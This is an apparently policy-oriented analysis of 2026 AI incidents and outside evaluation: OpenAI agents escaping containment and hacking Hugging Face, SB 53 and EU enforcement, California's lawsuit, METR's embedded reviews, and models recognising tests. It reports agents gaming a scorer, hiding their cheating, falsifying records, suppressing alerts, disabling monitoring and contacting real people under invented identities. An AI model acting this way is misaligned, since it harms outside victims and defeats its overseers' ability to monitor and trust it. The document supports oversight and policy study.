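OpenAI disclosed the incident within about a day of learning what had happened. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to tell the state. A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the long delay came before anyone at the company had put the facts together.

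The OpenAI team that saw unauthorised internet access in late May had evidence of a containment failure six weeks before the attack, but the people who handled the July outage didn't understand its significance. Uber had similarly filmed its test drivers but seldom watched the recordings. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A duty to report attacks on other companies could not have revealed the containment failure in time, but a duty to record and report every unauthorised internet connection might have, because it would have applied in May, whether or not anyone foresaw what came next.

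It is unclear whether the public would have heard about the incident if it had had no outside victim. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long. But OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed a different escape the day before, in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to a public website. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes that disclosure.

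OpenAI's record of disclosing smaller incidents is mixed. On July 28 it added that its models had also used exposed login details to get into a few accounts on other services. But the public learned only in September, from Reuters, that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

Anthropic announced on July 30 that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta disclosed similar incidents. KQED pointed out in July that the remaining developers' silence didn't mean they had had no incidents. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer's models have never escaped, or whether the developer hasn't checked or hasn't disclosed what it found, which is the situation Dye described in 1985.

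### What the companies told officials

European accounts of when officials found out seem to conflict. Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complaining that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both can be right, because the companies could have briefed the Commission without telling members of Parliament. OpenAI's notice was also short, since the company went public only about a day after identifying its agents.

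In California, OpenAI did not have to report the incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. SB 53 mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

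SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such deception. News coverage generally treated OpenAI's test as exempt for that reason. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, and the agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption doesn't apply. The state might still be right that no report was due, because the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the law doesn't explain how to judge that.

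OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. It may also have mentioned the incident in its next summary to California, but the public can't check because those summaries are confidential. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### How METR changed the account

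On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. An investigation by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a different main motive. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce an answer for any task. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could keep it from detecting their cheating.

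The correction changes how a developer might prevent a repeat. Agents that already have the answers and break into another company to hide their cheating call for remedies such as closer monitoring or training that stops rewarding them for cheating. If they had broken in only to get the answers, a developer could have responded by guarding the answers better. OpenAI's report added that hiding the cheating was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents had found their answers.

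The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, sending some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They could explain the agents' motives because OpenAI let them read around 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. No outsider could have reconstructed this from Hugging Face's records alone.

But their inquiry was narrow. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to 13, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts part of their report. Mission Local reports that they had access only to events from June 26 onward, a month after an OpenAI team first noticed something wrong. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how well it responded.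 The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did but must rely on OpenAI to explain why its staff didn't stop them.

In its 37-page report, OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents. They could have received a standard prompt or one that urged them to succeed by any means, and an outsider would judge their behaviour differently in each case. OpenAI did disclose that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also had far more computing time to reason than customers can buy.

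The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's AI agent will attack someone, because customers rarely set impossible hacking tasks and their models have more safeguards. It is much better evidence about internal testing, where developers give such tasks to models with fewer safeguards.

### The response in Brussels

By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under its new powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. A company can be fined just for refusing such a request or giving a misleading answer, so the requests may produce evidence even if the research exemption covers the tests themselves.

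Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents (*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, The News International, 2026). The Commission has not yet had to defend that view. As of December 6, it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, but said it was still assessing the companies' replies. Unnamed sources in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Several lawyers doubt that the Act covers such a failure.

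If the Commission wins that argument, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. If it loses, developers will know that the Act does not apply to their most dangerous tests until they release the model. An investigation would be useful either way, because nobody has had to test the exemption yet.

Enforcement also depends on staff and access to models. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff at the end of July, and the AI Office had struggled for months to get access to some of them.

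### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The suit alleges that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and that its safety promises were deceptive, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

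OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The company has a point about disclosure, since the complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its admission in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings exposes them to lawsuits. But a company whose employees broke into someone's systems would also expect to be sued, even if it described the episode openly afterwards.

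The suit could fill the gap that METR's investigation left. If it goes ahead, the state can demand internal messages and question staff under oath about what they knew in May and June. That would resemble the federal investigation of Uber's fatal crash, and it could take as long.

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both that bill and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. An auditor might have asked how OpenAI would notice an agent that reached the internet. But a yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that grew from a first message in May to an attack in July.

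### How a release label can delay a system card

Many reports are due at release, so their timing depends on what a company counts as a release. In March 2025 Google made a new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, available to the public as "experimental" and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said it publishes such documents when a model becomes generally available, but people could already use this one. That September, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported concern among civil-society groups that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its voluntary safety commitments because of a "novel way to release new models".

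Three weeks is a short time, and an early trial with ordinary users can reveal problems that a company's own tests miss. But outsiders know least about the model during those weeks, and AI companies replace models so quickly that a card can be out of date soon after it appears.

SB 53 has since made this harder in California, because it requires a report when third parties get access to a model, whatever the company calls the release. The law exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a developer could still describe a limited preview as an evaluation, but would struggle to say the same of a model that anyone can use.

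Relabeling a model can remove the need for a system card. On July 21 OpenAI described the more capable of the two models that attacked Hugging Face as "pre-release". A week later it clarified that the model was an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release. Outsiders could have expected a system card for a pre-release model eventually, but developers don't have to publish one for a research prototype. OpenAI's incident report describes one of the model's failures in detail but doesn't include the results of its other safety tests.

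A published card also gives outsiders something to dispute. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this, and part of the argument was about the wording of the model's safety report, according to Fortune (2026). The group could make its case only because OpenAI had released the model and published the report.

### Secrecy and the fear of discouraging tests

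Developers have good reasons to keep some test results private. A detailed account of how a model broke out could help another model do the same. Evaluation methods also cost money to develop, and a regulator's files can leak. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the commercial argument for secrecy in court against a different California law, which requires companies to disclose their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

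These are reasons to limit publication, not to keep the results from officials. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle commercial secrets while checking what companies tell them. An AI regulator could do the same, though it would need secure offices and staff who understand the tests, which would be expensive.

The harder objection is that early duties could discourage developers from looking for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI ran its test to find out how dangerous its models were, and a developer that never ran one would have had nothing to report. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that rules that reach too far into research could deter useful experiments. California's old disengagement reports had a similar flaw, because they could reward a car company for testing less cautiously.

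The strength of the objection depends on what triggers the duty. A rule that required a report, and perhaps a delay, whenever a model showed a dangerous ability would reward developers for weak tests. Requiring a report when a model left its test environment would avoid this problem, because developers could run tests as demanding as they liked and have nothing to report if the model stayed contained. Companies might still be tempted to monitor less closely, because they can't report an escape they don't notice. Regulators could reduce that temptation by also requiring records of what the agents did and by treating a missed escape more severely than a reported one.

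Several proposals focus on escapes and similar incidents. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), with 420 signatories, calls for an international body to which organisations would have to report containment failures, and the reports would eventually become public. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log agent misbehaviour and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the worst cases. Publishing after a delay would give developers time to fix a weakness before others read about it.

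The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026. A company would be unlikely to ask for more reporting duties if it expected them to stop it from running hard tests, although a large developer may also expect such duties to burden its smaller competitors more.

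## Which outside evaluators test frontier models, and what they may publish

By late 2026, government institutes, nonprofit groups and a consulting firm were evaluating frontier models, some of them from inside the developers' offices. The developer usually decides who gets access, to which version of the model, and on what terms, so it may be able to choose its evaluator even if it can't choose its regulator.

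### How Mythos reached Britain and the EU

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic never made Mythos generally available, so a government that wanted to test it had to ask the company for access. The dates below come from The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*, and Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026).

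| Authority | What is known about its access | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Published results for Mythos 5 on August 4 | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Was testing Mythos 5 by September | An agreement in principle with Anthropic, reached in June |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Had found flaws in earlier work with Anthropic, which doesn't show whether or when it received Mythos | Agreements with developers |

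ENISA therefore started at least a month after AISI and five months after Anthropic's announcement. It had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its September 3 release. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to demand access to Mythos for ENISA. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. The EU's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, and the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary.

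There is little evidence that Anthropic was avoiding European rules. It agreed in principle to share the model two months before the Commission could have compelled it to. The comparison with OpenAI is also unfair, because OpenAI had just released Astra, while Anthropic was restricting Mythos to limit misuse. The Next Web gives no explanation from either side for the three months between the agreement and the handover, and the Commission has not said whether political pressure made a difference. Anthropic and ENISA may have spent the time on security arrangements, or Anthropic may have been in no hurry. The British and American institutes also had a head start, since Hersey reported that developers were already sharing models with them voluntarily in 2025.

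The Next Web presents ENISA's tests as an early example of Article 55 of the AI Act in practice. But that article mostly lists what developers must do, such as evaluating their models and reporting serious incidents. The Commission's power to evaluate a model comes from Article 92, and The Next Web describes the Mythos arrangement as voluntary. If it is voluntary, ENISA's access doesn't show how quickly the EU could obtain a model from a company that refused.

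American access is voluntary too. On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. China requires security assessments for public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, although those assessments are partly a tool of censorship.

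### Versions, safeguards and time

A model changes during training, so a test result depends on which version the evaluator receives. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints (versions saved during development) of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a similar comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, covering deception and sabotage. Seeing several versions can help an evaluator notice that a problem appeared or disappeared late in training. An evaluator who sees only an early version may report results that don't apply to the released model.

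Safeguards can change the result even more. Suppose a model can carry out 60 of 100 test attacks, but its safeguards block 57 of them. An evaluator who tests it without safeguards will report a success rate of 60 percent, and one who tests it with them will report 3 percent. Both are correct, but the first figure measures what a thief or a careless employee could do with the model, and the second what an ordinary customer could do. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos ENISA received. Anthropic has also released a restricted version, Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, so a reassuring result from ENISA would be hard to interpret unless readers knew which configuration it had tested.

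Short tests tend to make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, because evaluators need time to find the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had less time to test o3 in 2025 than it had for an earlier model. METR said it expected more effort to produce higher scores.

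Testing a finished model also reveals little about how a company uses it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in those months in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had received five passages missing from the public version, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a draft of an internal review (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*) that few outsiders could have known to ask for.

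### A British test with internet access

AISI's August results cover 122 runs of a fictional hacking scenario, using agents based on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve it. AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI gave the agents internet access, which Cai reports is part of its standard procedure, so they did not have to escape from anything. On an isolated network, no agent could have approached a real person without first breaking out, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and the same models might have had a clean record on this measure. An isolated test shows whether a model can get out, while AISI's test showed what the models did once online with instructions to follow. Many customers give their agents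 internet access, so AISI's test was more realistic in that respect.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8 percent of runs, and if the runs were independent, the true rate for this scenario could plausibly be about 4 to 15 percent. Anthropic's model took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's took two. That difference is hard to interpret because Reuters doesn't say how many runs each model had, and one bad run can contain several actions. Both of OpenAI's actions involved using the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden, and a simple count gives them the same weight as inventing a person.

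A supposedly isolated test can put outsiders at risk, as open testing does. OpenAI disclosed the same day that a mistake by Irregular, a private testing company, had let its agents reach the internet. An evaluator's report should therefore state both the connections the agents were meant to have and those they actually had.

AISI depends on developers for access but still published these findings, so a voluntary arrangement doesn't necessarily prevent an evaluator from publishing. AISI did not say which company's agent had created the fake identities, but Anthropic confirmed that the agent was its own.

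### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies were meanwhile in private talks, seeking considerable control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to stop an evaluator from working inside two companies at once.

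That would protect secrets but make the companies harder to compare. Someone who has seen two developers' internal tests can tell whether they use the same word for different things. Outsiders have had trouble doing this since Waymo and Uber first published their disengagement counts.

Anthropic disputed part of Reuters' account. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and signs off reports from new ones (Stan 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). A firm therefore has the least freedom to publish while it is new, before readers have had much chance to judge its reliability.

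Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

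| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of the company's own risk-assessment team | METR publishes its conclusions, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Firms new to Anthropic | Set by each agreement | Anthropic reviews and approves their reports |
| OpenAI's four assessors | An agreed scope for each | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential details and request delays |

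*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that Anthropic gave six people from METR the same kind of internal access as employees and cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. This access is broader than access to a model alone, because the evaluator can watch a model develop and ask employees what worries them. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, whose different methods may catch different faults. However, an agreed scope can exclude awkward subjects, as when METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack left out OpenAI's safeguards.

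The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, extends outside review to more companies. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. Whether the auditors can choose their own questions and publish the answers matters more than the deadline.

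### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

On November 5, METR published its first major report under its closer relationship with Anthropic. The report assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find faults. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

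METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The public can examine some of METR's reasoning. On one index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

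METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable goal, but the same information can be the best evidence of risk, and Anthropic decided what the public could see.

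METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the missing evidence exists and that an outsider has seen it, which is more than they usually know about a firm that discloses nothing. They still can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain.

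METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows that outside review of private evidence is still useful. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It said there that a factor above two was plausible, but that the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

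Anthropic's public statement was literally compatible with 1.97, but also with 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So the redactions did not stop METR from publishing a conclusion Anthropic might have preferred to avoid.

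The redactions in the November assessment were also more extensive than those in METR's earlier work. METR said that, except where noted, the companies' redactions in the February pilot removed nothing important to its conclusions. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting one of its conclusions, and expected the company to revise the public version. The November assessment relied more on commercially valuable information, which probably explains much of the difference in redactions. If so, redactions are likely to increase as AI does more of the work of building AI.

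### How independent the evaluators are

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but accepted free use of its models. The newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this isn't enough to make METR independent. METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR has acknowledged, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to decline an audit. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government examiner.

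The point about authority is the more serious of the two. Friends can still publish unwelcome findings, as METR did in May and November, but an evaluator that wants to come back next year has a reason to avoid disputes over redactions. METR's record is evidence against the strongest version of Gyges's claim, that such an evaluator is no check at all. It is weaker evidence about what METR would do if it thought Anthropic should stop training a model.

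Paying the evaluator creates a different problem. In September Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it useful knowledge of how customers use the models but a commercial interest in the models' success.

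### When a model recognises the test

Even an independent evaluator with full access may get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that this happens. Anthropic found signs of recognition in its models' internal activity in about 26 percent of problems from a popular coding benchmark and 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. Models do not always mention that they have recognised a test. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned it in about 9 percent of transcripts.

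Recognising a test also appears to affect how models behave. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers encouraged it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and a regulator would accept a rate of up to 10 percent in ordinary use. If recognising a test lowers the model's scheming rate by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20, and the model passes the test despite scheming 25 percent of the time in ordinary use.

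More runs of the same test won't reveal whether a model behaves differently in use. One model might always behave well in tests and never in use, while another behaves well half the time in both. If an evaluator mixes test-like and ordinary conditions equally and reports only the average, both models score 50 percent. The evaluator has to report the two conditions separately to tell the models apart. An evaluator who has only test-like conditions has no rate for ordinary conditions to reweight, like the driverless-car company that never drove on snow.

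If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it can break into that kind of computer, whether or not it recognised the test. A finding that a model rarely tries to break in is much less reliable if the model may have recognised the test. AISI's agents misbehaved even though some of them may have suspected a test, so that suspicion is not a reason to dismiss those results.

A second venue helps only if the test looks different to the model there. Two institutes that run the same benchmark may record the same good behaviour twice. Comparing test results with records of a company's real internal use would be more useful. Evaluators working inside the company are best placed to do this. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit procedure that compares test-like with ordinary conditions and then limits what the evaluator may claim. They have applied it only in retrospect, to three published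 incidents. The procedure can't help with a task that exists only as a test, because there is no ordinary use to compare it with.

### What governments share with each other

National institutes have some practice testing models together. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. That November, they and Singapore's institute ran a joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 for a new international network of AI safety institutes, and found that small differences in method could change a model's scores. Members of the network tested AI agents together in 2025, again mainly to improve their methods.

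These exercises are valuable because they separate differences between models from differences between testers. Every institute could test the same model because Llama 3.1 was free to download. But with Mythos, each government depends on its own arrangement with Anthropic, and ENISA can't compare its results with AISI's unless it knows that both had the same version and safeguards. Joint exercises also don't oblige an institute to share what it learns about a model it received in confidence. ENISA could read what AISI published in August, but there is no public information on whether it saw the full records.

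METR says it works with AISI, gives technical help to the European AI Office and has carried out risk assessments with five developers. Its methods can therefore spread informally between countries even when confidential results can't. But several governments and companies may also come to share METR's blind spots.

### The case for common audit standards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits. The first matches the best current practice. The paper recommends that the leading developers soon reach the second, where auditors have more access to private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

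The proposals also address the search for a favourable auditor, the practice most similar to jurisdiction shopping. Developers and auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, and people would have to wait before moving from one to the other. A separate body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Regulators would in some cases receive the full report, while the public would see a redacted version. Each audit would also state when its conclusions expire. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the work well, but their organisations could gain from demand for audits.

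AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature because there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors, by contrast, can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the figures mean. AI companies may also have trained their models to do well on the available tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore wants more of the underlying evidence made public so that other researchers can debate it.

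Cotra is right that official endorsement could make immature science look settled. But governments could require evaluators to disclose their test conditions and any redactions without first agreeing on what makes a model safe. Disclosure alone would have made the Mythos tests easier to compare.

Wider access carries security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at its expense, and that in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. Every evaluator with copies of secret documents is another target. Keeping the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and equipment, as Anthropic does with METR, reduces that risk but leaves the developer in control of the records.

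METR's November assessment took roughly 28 person-weeks of work, a tiny expense relative to a frontier developer's budget, though a small company would feel it more. Critics worry more about delay. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that government review before release could slow innovation to "the speed of Washington". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to take a few days or weeks. METR's eleven weeks would be too long by that standard, but it was assessing a company's research and did not have to finish before a launch. Evaluators who already work inside the company can do much of their work while a model is still in training, so the final check can be short.
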